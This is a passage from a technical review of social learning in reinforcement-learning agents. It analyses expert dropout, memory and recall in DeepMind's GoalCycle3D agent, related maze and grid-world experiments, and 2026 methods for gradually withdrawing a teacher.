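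### A route or an order

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their agent's behaviour imitation, which they define as copying body movement. The budgerigar experiment fits this definition fairly well, since pulling and pushing are different movements. In GoalCycle3D, the agent moves in much the same way whichever direction it takes, but it visits places in a different sequence. The two-action result is therefore evidence that the agent learns a sequence of places.

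The result does not show whether the agent stored that sequence as a route over the ground or as an order of coloured spheres. Reversing the expert's direction reverses both, so an agent that had stored only one would still match the demonstration every time.

Psychologists have designed tasks that treat the two separately. *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* describes experiments in which people watch a sequence and reproduce it after a short delay. In one version, the correct sequence depends on which pictures the person selects, such as a pear, then pliers, then a basketball. In the other, it depends on where the pictures are, such as the bottom of the screen, then the top right, then the centre left. *Social learning in humans and other animals* reports that macaques can learn the order of a set of images regardless of the exact movements needed to touch them.

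An agent that can repeat a route may not have learned the order of a set of objects. According to *Neural responses when learning spatial and object sequencing tasks via imitation*, studies of children suggest that the ability to copy sequences of objects develops differently from the ability to copy sequences of locations, although this result does not show how a neural network stores a sequence.

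The DeepMind team suggested a test that moves the spheres when the expert disappears but keeps their order, though it did not run it. An agent that had stored the order by colour could look for the next sphere in its new position and keep scoring.

Success in this test would be easier to interpret than failure. Spheres never move during a training episode, so an agent that had learned the order might still fail when they did. The experimenters could reduce this ambiguity by swapping two spheres, so that every old position still contained a sphere.

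Suppose the order is A, B, C, D and that A and B swap places. An agent that repeats its old route now visits B, A, C and D. It earns a point for going from B to A, because moves between neighbours in the cycle are rewarded in either direction, but loses a point for going from A to C. It then earns a point for going from C to D and loses one for returning to B. The agent would average zero per sphere, while an agent that followed the colours would still earn a point at each. A confused agent would probably wander or avoid the spheres, which the researchers could see from its path.

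The rearrangeable grid world in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* comes close to this idea because its agents can apply what they learned from an expert in new conditions. But they keep that knowledge across episodes, so the result does not show what DeepMind's agent stores in memory during a single episode.

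## Training partly alone

An agent that trains only beside an expert gets no reward for learning to do the task alone. The simplest remedy is to remove the expert from some episodes. Suppose an agent earns 20 points per episode by following an expert and *s* points if it can do the task alone, and a fraction *q* of training episodes are solo. An agent that can only follow averages 20(1 − *q*) points per episode, while one that can also do the task alone averages 20(1 − *q*) + *qs*. The incentive to learn the solo skill is therefore *qs* points per episode.

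This suggests making *q* large, but a beginner may get no reward alone, and a policy gradient does not change the weights after an episode without reward. In a task with penalties, the agent can even learn to avoid the task from early solo episodes. The timing of the solo episodes may therefore matter as much as their number.

### Hiding the expert more and more often

Borsa and colleagues tried this remedy on the maze agents that waited in their starting room when the expert was missing. They had trained these agents with A3C, a standard algorithm in which a network learns both a policy and an estimate of the expected reward from each state. One version of the network had no memory, and the other had a small LSTM of 32 units. In the first experiments the agents saw the whole maze from above, so even the network without memory could see where the expert was.

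The team then restricted the view to a window the size of one room, centred on the agent, so that the agent had to keep the expert in sight. Training began in a single room, where the expert made no difference, and continued in mazes of two, three and four rooms. In the two largest mazes, agents with an expert did as well as, or slightly better than, solitary agents that could see the goal whenever it came into view. Agents with an expert eventually performed equally well whether or not the goal was ever visible to them. Borsa and colleagues took this as a sign that these agents were using only the expert's behaviour, and videos of the agents supported that interpretation.

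To break the agent's dependence on the expert, the researchers hid the expert with a probability that increased during training. It started at 0.25, rose to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, then to 0.75 and finally to 1, when the agent was always alone. By the end, the agent could handle the maze without the expert.

The agent could learn the maze's fixed layout, but the goal's position changed, and without the expert the agent could not know it in advance. Managing alone therefore meant knowing the layout and searching it efficiently, which is slower than following an expert that can see the goal.

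The paper gives no score for the independent agent. It also doesn't compare the gradual schedule with sudden removal, or the final agent with one that trained alone for the same number of steps. The experiment shows that an agent can overcome its dependence on the expert, but not that it gained anything lasting from it. Borsa and colleagues also don't specify whether they hid the expert for whole episodes or shorter stretches, though this no longer matters once the probability of hiding it reaches 1.

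Removing the expert gradually may help, partly because the agent keeps earning reward by following the expert while it also practises alone. If the expert is removed suddenly, an agent that stays in its starting room would rarely reach a goal, so it would have few rewards to learn from.

In another experiment, the team did compare its learner with a solitary one. In a physics simulation, a four-legged learner first trained in a small room with an expert that could see a goal the learner could not. It then moved to a pair of rooms with a new expert and a goal that both could see. It began reaching the goal much earlier in training than a four-legged agent that had learned to walk without an expert, but after the researchers removed the expert, the two eventually performed equally well.

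An agent can learn from an expert without moving as the expert does. Borsa and colleagues repeated the maze experiments with a learner that could move diagonally, while the expert could move only along the grid. The learner chose diagonal moves more than half the time.

### Mixing solo and social episodes

Practising alone is riskier in GoalCycle, the grid world where an agent loses 1.5 points for visiting a goal out of order. Ndousse and colleagues trained agents there beside two experts and added a prediction loss that helped the agents learn from what the experts did. They tested one of these agents at intervals during training, both with and without experts.

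This was the agent that lost its ability to solve the task alone. Its solo score began to fall after about 500,000 episodes, while its score with the experts present was still rising.

The rewards may explain this. With three goals, an agent that already knows how to search for the order loses little by doing so. Its first guess is right half the time. A wrong guess loses 1.5 points but leaves only one possible order, and the next two correct goals earn back more than that. If an expert is present, however, the agent can avoid even this small loss by waiting and then following the expert. Training beside experts therefore favours waiting, and the agent never experiences an episode in which no expert comes and waiting is useless.

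Ndousse and colleagues took a copy of the agent saved at about 500,000 episodes and continued training it on a different mixture, 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent with experts. This version could still solve the three-goal game alone. With experts present, it did about as well as the original agent in both that game and an unfamiliar four-goal game.

The agent also outscored agents that had trained alone from the start, but this is a weak comparison because none of those agents got past the first goal. Ndousse and colleagues conclude that social learning lets agents discover skills they could not discover alone. But their experts had discovered the skill without an expert to follow, because the penalty started low. In one example, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 and then continued with a penalty of 1. A solitary agent trained this way would have been a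 more demanding comparison.

The evidence for the mixture comes from a single training run, which the paper reports as curves without listing the scores. Ndousse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly explore ways of combining the two kinds of episode. We therefore don't know whether 25 per cent solo training would have been enough, or whether other runs would give the same result. They might not, because some agents that trained beside experts with an auxiliary loss reached the experts' level while others failed to learn at all.

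The timing of the solo episodes may also have mattered. They began when the agent could still find the order by itself, or had only just started to lose that ability, so there was still correct behavior to reward. If three-quarters of the episodes had been solo from the beginning, the agent might well have learned to stop after one goal, as the solitary agents did. The experiment is good evidence that solo practice can preserve a skill, but weaker evidence that it can restore one. Borsa's maze agent is a better example of a skill being restored.

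### Moving to new environments

An agent that has learned to use experts may be able to do so in places where its own skills are inadequate. Ndousse and colleagues took agents trained in the three-goal game and tested them, without further training, in three environments with new experts:

- GoalCycle with four goals;
- Four Rooms, a 17 × 17 board where walls may hide a single goal;
- a 19 × 19 maze, also with a single goal.

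The agents that had learned from experts did better than those that had trained alone or imitated recorded behaviour. In the four-goal game and the maze, they also did better than the experts they had originally trained with. Those experts got large negative scores in the four-goal game because they kept visiting goals in the wrong order. Their method for finding the order had worked with three goals but did not work with four.

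The learners still did better than the comparison agents when the maze also contained two agents that moved at random, so the learners were not simply following any nearby agent.

But an expert was present in all these tests. They show that agents can still follow an expert in new places, as Borsa's agents did when they moved from four rooms to nine, but they don't measure what an agent could do there alone. Ndousse and colleagues write that their agents do better in solo "transfer environments", but that result comes from the original three-goal game with the experts removed. No one has tested whether an agent trained on the mixture could solve an unfamiliar maze alone.

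### Removing the expert between episodes

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, an April 2026 simulation study by Silja Keßler and colleagues, separates learning beside an expert from acting alone more cleanly, using much simpler agents. Each learner played 20 episodes in the same 10 × 10 grid, which had walls and four reward sites worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. An episode ended when the learner obtained a positive reward or after 40 moves, and each move without a positive reward lost the learner 1 point. An expert that had already practised for 120 episodes was present for the first ten episodes. The last ten tested the learners without the expert, though they kept learning from their own experience.

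Each agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a) in place of the neural network weights used in the other experiments. Each value estimates the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and the table persists from one episode to the next. Half of the learners are model-free, so they update a value only when they take the corresponding action. The other half are model-based. They also learn which state each action leads to, and after every real move they replay remembered moves to improve their values.

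Keßler and colleagues gave the learners two simple ways of using the expert, neither of which involves working out what the expert wants. One is decision biasing, which mixes the learner's own policy with a tendency to move towards the expert:

π = (1 − ω) · π_own + ω · π_towards expert

The larger ω is, the more the expert determines where the learner goes, but the learner's values change only through the rewards it then experiences. The other method, value shaping, changes the values directly by adding a bonus κ to the learner's Q(s, a) when the expert takes action *a* in state *s*. This requires access to the expert's actions, which the agents in GoalCycle and Borsa's mazes did not have.

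While the expert was present, all the social learners outscored the best solitary learner, and those that used value shaping reached the expert's level. The differences became clearer after the expert left. The table summarises the results over 1,000 simulations.

| Use of the expert | Model-free learner after the expert left | Model-based learner after the expert left |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | Fell below the solitary model-free learner | Kept improving and overtook both value-shaping learners |
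| Value shaping | Held its level | Held its level |

The model-free learner with decision biasing is the closest of these to a pure follower. Moving towards the expert kept it on a few paths, so it learned little about the rest of the grid. Its poor values did little harm while the expert guided its moves, but afterwards it had only those values to choose by. The model-based learner also followed the expert, but it could use its knowledge of the grid to work out better values once it was free to choose. Replaying moves let it practise without the expert.

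By the end, every social learner except the model-free one with decision biasing had stored values closer to the expert's than the solitary learners had. The resemblance was strongest near the rewards. Both model-based social learners also ended with a more expert-like model of which moves led where. This was because following the expert had given them similar experience, not because they had copied its model.

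In two further experiments, Keßler and colleagues changed the task as the expert left. When they swapped the values of two reward sites, most learners did worse at first, and value shaping could now hurt performance because its bonuses might favor the wrong site. All the model-based learners recovered. When they instead moved the starting positions by one square, most social learners did worse briefly and then returned to their earlier level. The performance of the model-free learner with decision biasing collapsed in both experiments.

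The tuning may have made this collapse worse. The team chose settings such as ω to maximise the social learners' scores over the first ten episodes, when the expert was always there, but used all 20 episodes for the solitary learners. Tuning this way favours reliance on the expert, as does training a neural network beside a permanent expert, because neither process includes how well the learner does alone. The researchers saw this happen with the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience changes the stored values. When they tuned it for the social learners, it became so low that the learners barely learned from their own experience and did poorly in the test, so the researchers used the solitary learners' rates instead. Including some solo episodes in the tuning would show how much of the remaining collapse comes from decision biasing itself.

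### Deciding when to withdraw the expert

Borsa and colleagues set their schedule in advance, and Ndousse and colleagues changed the mixture once. Several methods from 2026 withdraw a teacher in a more controlled way, but they are only analogous to this problem because the teacher acts for the learner or guides it, and is not an expert that the learner can see in a shared environment.

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, let the expert and the learner take turns at the controls. They divide each training episode into blocks of a fixed number of steps. A random draw gives each block to the expert with probability λ and otherwise to the learner. Training adjusts λ along with the learner's weights, using the gradient

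∂J/∂λ = Σ_j Γ^j · E[a_E(s_j) − a_A(s_j)]

where J is the expected return, Γ is the discount over one block and s_j is the state at the start of block *j*. The terms a_E and a_A measure how much better than average a block turns out if the expert or the learner plays it. The expert's share therefore rises while its blocks go better than the learner's, and falls once the learner is ahead.

If the learner only matches the expert, the gradient is zero, so the expert keeps its share of control and the learner may never get to act alone. To prevent this, Affinita and colleagues subtract a penalty, c_E·σ·λ, from the objective that determines λ, where c_E is a constant and σ is the spread of the block results. The expert then keeps control only while it outperforms the learner by a clear margin. In tests on 34 tasks, the expert's share fell to zero as the learner improved, and fell faster for weaker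 experts. The final learners did at least as well as learners trained without an expert.

The same rule could go wrong with a visible expert. Affinita's learner chooses its own actions throughout its blocks, so its results reflect what it can do. But an agent that follows a visible expert can match its score without knowing anything about the task. If researchers withdrew the expert as soon as the two scores were equal, they would withdraw it from agents that still depended on it. They would need to base the decision on episodes without the expert.

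*SKILL0* (2026) describes a method that includes such a comparison, although it withdraws written advice rather than an expert. A language-model agent starts training with texts that describe useful skills. At regular intervals, the method measures how well the agent does with and without each text, and uses the difference to decide which texts to keep. It lowers the number of texts allowed in stages until the agent has none.

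Other methods reduce the expert's role on a schedule. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), a teacher model takes some of the student's turns during a task, with a probability that falls smoothly to zero over the first 80 per cent of training. For the remaining 20 per cent, the student takes every turn but still trains to match the teacher's outputs.

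There is also evidence that keeping a teacher for too long can hold a student back. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) compares permanent and temporary guidance for language-model agents in three simulated environments. The teachers' success rates were 0.74 in ALFWorld (household tasks), 0.59 in WebShop (online shopping) and 0.33 in ScienceWorld (science experiments). Students with permanent guidance levelled off at around these rates, while students that lost their teacher after reaching a set level of competence went on to exceed all three. The permanent teacher limited its students because they were still being trained to match it. A learner beside a visible expert isn't trained to match it, so it is free to do better, but it may have little incentive to do so.

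### What solo episodes cannot teach

Under any schedule, solo training can only improve the knowledge and skills an agent has at the start of an episode. These may include the layout of a maze or a method for finding the order of three goals, but not the order itself if it changes every episode.

Mixing solo episodes with episodes in which the expert stays throughout gives the agent no reason to remember a demonstration, because it either has an expert to follow the whole time or has seen nothing to remember. In the earlier comparison, the scores of a pure follower and an agent that remembers differ only if the expert leaves partway through an episode. If three-quarters of the episodes are solo and the expert stays throughout the rest, both agents average 5 of a possible 20 points, and their scores are also equal at any other proportion.

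Solo training can still help by teaching the agent to find the missing information itself, if doing so doesn't lose too much reward. Borsa and colleagues tested agents in a world with two identical-looking fruits, one worth 1 point and the other −0.1. The expert didn't know which was which either, but it changed colour after eating, and the colour showed whether it had chosen well. A learner with memory learned to wait for the expert to try a fruit and then go straight to the good one. Alone, it tried one at random and, if that was the bad one, went to the other. Guessing lost it only 0.05 points on average. In five-goal GoalCycle3D, guessing lost too much reward for DeepMind's solitary agents to learn this way.

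Solo practice might also improve recall indirectly. To solve the three-goal game alone, an agent must remember which moves brought a reward and which a penalty. An agent that follows an expert collects rewards along the way, and might use the same memory to continue after the expert leaves. Ndousse and colleagues reported no test in which the experts disappeared partway through an episode, so their results don't show whether this happens.

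## Hiding the expert during an episode, and the memory that replaces it

An agent benefits from remembering a demonstration only if the expert shows the order and then leaves. Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind therefore make the expert disappear and reappear during training episodes, a method they call expert dropout. Earlier researchers had varied the expert's presence between episodes, but Bhoopchand and colleagues believe they were the first to vary it within one.

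### Four dropout schemes

Let e_t be 1 if the expert is visible at step t and 0 if it is hidden, which means that no player's sensors detect it. A dropout scheme is a rule f that determines the next state from the current one and the time:

e_{t+1} = f(e_t, t)

Bhoopchand and colleagues define four such rules. In the table, N is the number of steps in the episode and p is a fixed switching probability.

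| Scheme | Next state | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | Always 1 | Following |
| Full dropout | Always 0 | Finding the order alone |
| Half dropout | 1 up to step N/2, then 0 | Following, then recall |
| Probabilistic dropout | 1 − e_t with probability p, otherwise e_t | Following and recall, at unpredictable times |

The CT score compares episodes with no dropout, full dropout and half dropout. The team trained the agents with probabilistic dropout, except for comparison agents that always or never had the expert.

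Half dropout would also reward recall, but the team did not train an agent on it to test whether it works as well. Probabilistic dropout likely has at least one advantage. If the expert always left at step 900, an agent could ignore the order for most of the first half and store only the last lap before the departure. Under the probabilistic rule, a visible expert has probability p of disappearing at the next step, however long it has been there, so an agent that puts off storing the order risks losing the demonstration.

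### What different switching rates teach

The expert switches between visible and hidden with probability p at each step, so it switches about 1,800p times in an episode of 1,800 steps, and each visible or hidden period lasts 1/p steps on average. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, MEDAL-ADR began training with p = 20/1800. As the agent improved, the training system widened the range of p until it extended from 2/1800 to 40/1800.

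We can compare these runs with the time the expert needs for a lap. In a five-goal world 32 metres across, the bot averaged 23.5 points. If those episodes had the usual 1,800 steps, it reached a sphere about every 77 steps and completed a lap in about 383. Training began in worlds 20 metres across. If travel time is proportional to the world's width, the bot would need about 48 steps per sphere and 240 per lap in those worlds. These figures are rough because the bot's speed also varied during training.

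| Switching probability | Expected switches | Mean length of a run | Hidden runs longer than a 240-step lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/1800 | 2 | 900 steps | 77% |
| 20/1800 | 20 | 90 steps | 7% |
| 40/1800 | 40 | 45 steps | 0.5% |

The last column ignores the end of the episode, which cuts some runs short.

At 40/1800, the expert is typically visible for about one trip between spheres and then hidden for about as long. An agent can get through most of these gaps by remembering which sphere the expert was heading to and continuing there. It rarely sees a whole lap without interruption, so it has to combine fragments to learn the complete order.

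At a switching rate of 2/1800, visible and hidden runs each last almost four laps on average in a small world. To keep earning reward through a hidden run, an agent needs to remember the whole order of spheres, because one that remembers only the next sphere would soon have to stop. But the number of switches varies a great deal. In about 14 per cent of episodes the expert never switches between visible and hidden, which makes these episodes equivalent to the all-or-nothing episodes of solo training.

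The middle rate requires the agent to remember one or two spheres ahead in most gaps and a full lap in a few. This may suit an agent early in training, because it can earn some reward with a short memory and more as its memory lengthens. The team did not compare different starting rates, so this is a guess.

Probabilistic dropout gives the agent a much larger incentive to remember than an occasional departure. Suppose again that correct play earns 20 points per episode, and that the expert is visible at the start. At a rate of 2/1800, the expert is visible for about 62 per cent of the episode on average, so a pure follower earns about 12 points, about 8 fewer than an agent that remembers perfectly. At the two higher rates the follower earns about 10, or less if it needs time to catch up whenever the expert reappears. In the earlier example, where the expert left halfway through one episode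 in ten, the difference was only one point.

Some evidence suggests that the agent can piece together a demonstration it saw only in parts. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes tests of the agent MEDAL-ADR with experts that moved at various speeds, disappeared at various rates, and left for good after 900 steps. MEDAL-ADR remembered the demonstrated order consistently across these conditions. The tests took place in flat, empty worlds 23 metres across, where an agent that loses sight of the expert can easily find it again.

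### From the sensors to an action

At every step, each LIDAR ray gives the network nine numbers. A convolutional layer applies the same 24 filters to each 2 × 2 patch of rays. The network then appends the reward from the previous step and passes everything through three more layers, which produce an encoded observation of 256 numbers.

The encoded observation, x_t, goes into an LSTM with 512 units. A standard LSTM updates its memory as follows:

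c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

b_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here c_t is the memory after step t and g_t is the new content the network could add to it. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t each contain one number between 0 and 1 for every unit. They determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to pass on. The network calculates the gates and the new content from x_t and the previous output b_{t−1}.

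Bhoopchand and colleagues call the output b_t the agent's belief. It consists of 512 numbers whose meaning is determined by training, whereas an exact belief state is a list of probabilities. The belief goes to three further parts of the network, one that produces the policy, one that estimates the value of actions, and one that predicts the expert's position for the attention loss during training. The policy controls five movements at once: forwards or backwards, left or right, turning, looking up or down, and jumping or crouching.

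Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, purple, and the expert disappears after one lap, just as the agent leaves the green sphere. The agent's sensors still detect the other spheres, but they don't show that yellow comes next. In another episode with the same layout, purple might come next, and x_t would be identical. The agent can choose correctly in both episodes only if its memory differs between them.

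The agent has little to remember. Five spheres form 12 possible circuits if we ignore direction. Once the agent has seen the expert go from red to blue, six circuits remain. After blue to green there are two, and after green to yellow only one. An agent that trusts the expert can work out the whole order from three consecutive trips. Including direction, there are 24 possible orders, and storing one of them takes less than five bits. With 512 units, the LSTM should have ample room for this. Training the network to record the order and keep it intact for hundreds of steps is harder.

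### How reward trains the memory

The agent trains with an algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). For each situation, MPO samples 100 actions from the current policy and weights each one in proportion to

exp(Q/η)

where Q is the network's estimate of the future reward after that action and η is an adjustable temperature. It then changes the policy so that actions with larger weights become more probable, while limiting how far the policy moves in one update. At the initial temperature of 0.325, an action worth half a point more than another gets about 4.7 times its weight.

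In the example, moving towards yellow has the higher value in one episode, and moving towards purple does in the other. If the agent's belief is the same in both, its policy must also be the same, and the two updates push it in opposite directions. But if the LSTM has kept even a faint trace of the earlier spheres, the policy can use it to choose differently in the two episodes. Backpropagation through the LSTM's earlier steps then adjusts the gate weights so that the network records and preserves the trace better.

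Reward the agent earns while the expert is hidden can change what the network stores while the expert is visible. If the expert never leaves, this effect is almost absent, because the expert's current position already distinguishes one episode from another.

MPO also discounts future reward, by a factor of 0.99387 per step in this agent, so a point about 113 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. This limits how far ahead the agent plans, but not how old its useful memories can be. If the next sphere is 50 steps away, its reward counts for about 73 per cent of its value, even if the agent saw the demonstration 500 steps ago.

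The 800-step training window sets a stricter limit, because an update cannot improve how the network stored information before the window began. At the two higher switching rates, nearly every window includes both visible and hidden stretches. At 2/1800, about 41 per cent of windows include no switch. If the expert is visible throughout such a window, the agent practises only following. If the expert is hidden throughout, the agent can practise using what it remembers, but the update can't improve how the network stored the demonstration.

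The window also has to be long enough for the agent to watch the order and repeat it. By the rough estimate above, 800 steps cover more than three laps in a 20-metre world but only about two in a 32-metre one. If a lap takes more than 400 steps, the window can't fit both a full demonstration and a full repetition. The agent can still learn from shorter stretches, since three trips determine a five-goal order, but it gets less practice at remembering a whole lap.

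### Training without memory or without dropout

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested which components matter by removing them one at a time from MEDAL, the version of MEDAL-ADR without adaptive task difficulty. They trained each resulting agent in five-goal worlds 20 metres across with very few obstacles, then tested it on five-goal probe tasks in empty worlds. They averaged each agent's results over ten training runs with different random seeds.

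In one version, the team replaced the LSTM with ordinary layers of the same size. This network still received the current observation and the previous reward, but could carry nothing else from one step to the next. Its score and average CT score were both zero. The team attributes this to the agent's inability, without memory, to connect what it observes now with what it observed earlier.

That explains why the agent could not recall the order, but it is less clear why it could not even follow, since a network without memory can in principle walk towards an expert that it sees. The LIDAR may have made this difficult. Its fourteen rays are spread evenly around a circle, about 26 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of roughly 4.5 metres at a distance of 10 metres. An expert could easily go undetected in these gaps, and the agent would need memory just to keep track of it. The dropout may also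 have contributed, because an agent without memory would lose points if it touched spheres at random while the expert was hidden, and might learn to avoid them. Training the same network with an expert that is always visible would help separate these explanations.

ME-AL, the version without dropout, had a memory, but its expert never left. It earned more than MEDAL early in training but reached a lower CT score, both in training and on the probe tasks. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* attributes the early advantage to the expert's constant presence and describes ME-AL as more sample-efficient, meaning that it needs less experience to reach a given score. But the comparison is probably unequal. If the scores come from each agent's own training episodes, ME-AL could follow the expert all the time and MEDAL only about half the time, so ME-AL could have earned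 more even if both agents had learned to follow equally fast.

The difference in CT scores is better evidence, because the team calculates the score from the same three kinds of episode for both agents. If two agents follow equally well and can do nothing alone, recall can raise the CT score by at most 0.25, so a modest difference between the curves could represent a large difference in memory. The recall trials measure that difference more directly.

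The published paper suggests that dropout is probably essential for recall in any task of this kind. It argues that agents trained like ME-AL do not learn recall even in the grid world. For this it cites Ndousse and colleagues, who did not report testing recall. The evidence that a permanent expert prevents recall comes mainly from DeepMind's three-dimensional task.

In that task, an agent also seems to learn to follow before it learns to remember. In a small, empty world, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw an agent outgrow the bot. It first learned to follow the bot, with a CT score of about 0.75, and only then began to remember the order while the bot was hidden. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* suggests that an agent must learn to follow first, which is plausible because an agent that has never stayed with the expert rarely has a correct sequence to store.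 The team did not test whether an agent could learn both at once.

### Recall after the expert has gone

The team ran the recall trials in the worlds from the four-goal probe tasks, once with the scripted bot as the expert and once with the recorded human. Each run had ten trials of 900 steps, and the expert was visible only in the first trial. Neither MEDAL-ADR nor ME-AL had trained on four-goal games or with a human.

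Bhoopchand and colleagues found that MEDAL-ADR could still solve the task in the first trial without the expert, whereas ME-AL could not. MEDAL-ADR then kept a good score for several more trials after both kinds of demonstration, so its memory does not depend on the bot's particular way of moving.

The trials do not isolate the effect of dropout, although the paper presents them as a comparison of agents trained with and without it. MEDAL-ADR also trained with adaptive task difficulty, which exposed it to larger and more varied worlds, while ME-AL trained only in small worlds with few obstacles. Running the same trials with MEDAL, which differs from ME-AL only in dropout, would have isolated the effect. The simplest reading is still that dropout made the main difference, since ME-AL did not need to store the order during training and stopped earning reward as soon as it had to remember it.

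Other tests used the normalised score to compare recall across different games. The team classified the games by how often the shortest path through the spheres crosses itself:

- With five goals, as in training, MEDAL-ADR remembered perfectly whatever the number of crossings.
- With four goals, it remembered well.
- With six goals, it remembered well if the path had no crossings. If the path had many, it could follow perfectly but not remember.

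The six-goal result without crossings may be weak evidence that the agent remembers the full order of the goals. A path that never crosses itself goes round the spheres in a ring, so an agent could repeat it by remembering only the direction and moving to the next sphere around the ring. This shortcut fails when a path crosses itself, so the agent's perfect recall of five-goal paths with crossings is better evidence that it stores a sequence. Its failure on six-goal paths with crossings suggests that what it learned does not extend easily to longer sequences.

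Erratic movement by the expert also disrupted recall more than following. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that MEDAL-ADR, which had never trained with noise in the expert's movement, could remember the order until the noise exceeded 30 per cent, but could still follow the expert at 50 per cent. Following requires only a rough idea of where the expert is now, while recall requires extracting a sequence from the expert's whole path.

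### Why recall outlasts the training episode

MEDAL-ADR trained only on episodes of 1,800 steps, but its recall lasted longer than that. This is probably because each lap refreshes the agent's memory of the order, though the team did not test this. The agent ends each lap where it started, with a similar memory, and the network receives no clock, so later laps can be much like earlier ones.

The LSTM could lose more of the order over a longer lap. If one unit holds part of the order, receives no new content, and has a forget gate f_t that stays at 0.999, it retains 79 per cent of its original value after a 240-step lap and 68 per cent after a 383-step lap. If the gate stays at 0.99, the unit retains 9 per cent and 2 per cent, respectively. A trained network can avoid some of this loss by renewing the unit's content between spheres, but small errors still have more time to accumulate in a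 larger world.

This fits the gradual decline in MEDAL-ADR's score as worlds get larger. Longer laps allow fewer repetitions within the 800-step training window. The largest test worlds, about 31 metres across, were also outside the analysed agent's training range of 20 to 26 metres. The experiments do not show which of these factors contributes more.

The average score could fall smoothly even if the agent always lost the goal order suddenly, because it would do so at different times in different episodes. In a 20-metre world, the bot's speed implies about 220 steps for a four-goal lap, so nine trials without the expert contain about 37 laps. If the agent had a 3 per cent chance of losing the order on each lap and could never recover it, it would still know the order in 88 per cent of episodes after one such trial, but in only 32 per cent after nine. Plotting individual episodes would show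 whether the memory fades gradually or disappears suddenly.

Researchers could test whether the agent's laps refresh its memory by holding it still for a few hundred steps after the expert leaves and then releasing it. If it remembers less than it does after moving freely for the same time, the laps probably help maintain the memory. A fair test would include similar pauses in training, since otherwise the agent might do badly only because it had never experienced one.

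### The goal neuron

To learn how the LSTM represents the task, the DeepMind team also examined how much each of the 512 values in the belief varied during an episode. They found one, number 123, that rose and fell in a regular rhythm, and called it the goal neuron. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that its activation jumps when the agent enters a sphere and stays high while the agent is inside. It dips slightly just before the agent leaves, then drops sharply to around zero.

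These jumps continue after the expert has gone, so its presence does not cause them. Reward does not cause them either. When the agent entered the same sphere twice in a row, the neuron responded both times, though more weakly the second time, and only the first entry earned a point. The neuron's response was also weaker after the agent lost a point while alone, but not when the expert was present. The team hypothesizes that the neuron responds to the agent's expected reward rather than the reward it receives.

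A simpler explanation is that the neuron mainly detects that the agent is inside a sphere, which could be determined directly from the LIDAR readings. This would not explain why the response depends on reward and on the expert, but the neuron's other inputs might.

An agent that repeats a sequence needs a signal that it has completed one step and should move on to the next. The goal neuron could supply this signal, but it responds at every sphere, so it can't represent their order by itself. The team's evidence for the neuron is a correlation in a single trained agent. Replacing the neuron's activation with random values would show whether the agent needs it to continue. To locate the stored order, researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the next sphere from the agent's belief after the expert has left.

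### Comparison with meta-learning

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe their method as memory-based meta-learning, the approach RL² also takes. The main difference is that a typical meta-learning agent learns about a new task by trying actions and remembering which ones earned reward, while MEDAL-ADR gets most of its information from the expert's behaviour. It can therefore learn the order without losing reward through wrong guesses.

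The penalties in GoalCycle3D discourage a solitary learner from experimenting, but a follower can collect reward without guessing. When dropout then hides the expert, the follower benefits from remembering what it has already experienced. The same MPO updates train the agent to follow and to remember, so no special meta-learning algorithm is necessary.

The team also suggests that training gives the network a close to Bayes-optimal logic for cultural transmission, meaning that it makes nearly the best possible use of its evidence. For an expert that is always right, the ideal calculation is the one in the five-goal example, where three trips reduce the number of possible circuits from 12 to 6, then 2, then 1. MEDAL-ADR's perfect recall in five-goal games is consistent with near-optimal inference, but no one has measured whether it can reproduce the order after seeing three trips or needs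 to see several laps.

The claim cannot apply to the whole task. A player with a good memory can find the order by trial and error and lose only a few points, so the best policy would experiment when no expert appears. MEDAL-ADR fails the task if the expert bot is absent from the start, because it has learned to use evidence from an expert but not to gather evidence efficiently for itself.

### Comparison with recorded demonstrations

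Another way to avoid forgetting is to give the agent a recording. A policy conditioned on a demonstration *d* chooses its action from

π(a_t | o_t, *d*)

where o_t is the current observation. Such an agent can consult the same recording at every step, so the demonstration cannot fade. MEDAL-ADR instead chooses from

π(a_t | b_t)

and b_t has to contain whatever it still needs from the demonstration. The agent must decide what to store while the expert is moving, before it knows exactly when it will need the information.

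Bhoopchand and colleagues contrast their agent with earlier methods that learn a new task from one or a few demonstrations recorded from the performer's point of view. Their agent watches the expert from outside and does not need to match their viewpoints. It also needs no separate recording, because the demonstration is part of the same stream of experience in which it acts. The team gives the example of a kitchen robot that could adapt to a new chef without sending recordings to a central server.

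A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, could combine features of both approaches. It keeps a record of recent observations and can draw on any of them directly, whereas an LSTM has to compress them into a memory of fixed size. The full demonstration would remain available until it fell outside the transformer's context window. In GoalCycle3D, the agent's own correct laps would by then have replaced it in the record. But a longer memory would not by itself solve the incentive problem. A transformer trained beside a permanent expert could follow the expert's current position, as an LSTM does, and training would give it no more incentive to use earlier observations.

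Dropout gives the agent an incentive to remember only if the designers can hide the expert during training. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge this and list other assumptions of their method, including short episodes and a correct order that stays the same until the end. If the order changed after the expert left, the agent would lose points by following the one it remembered, and nothing in its training would have taught it to stop.

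## Auxiliary losses that make the agent notice the expert

Hiding the expert teaches an agent to remember a demonstration only if the agent has already learned to use the expert. This is hard to learn because the expert makes up a very small part of the network's input. In GoalCycle, an expert covers one of the 49 tiles in the learner's view, or about 2 per cent. In GoalCycle3D, the LIDAR casts 196 rays, and only one or none may hit an expert 10 metres away. An untrained network treats the inputs that represent the expert no differently from those that represent a nearby obstacle.

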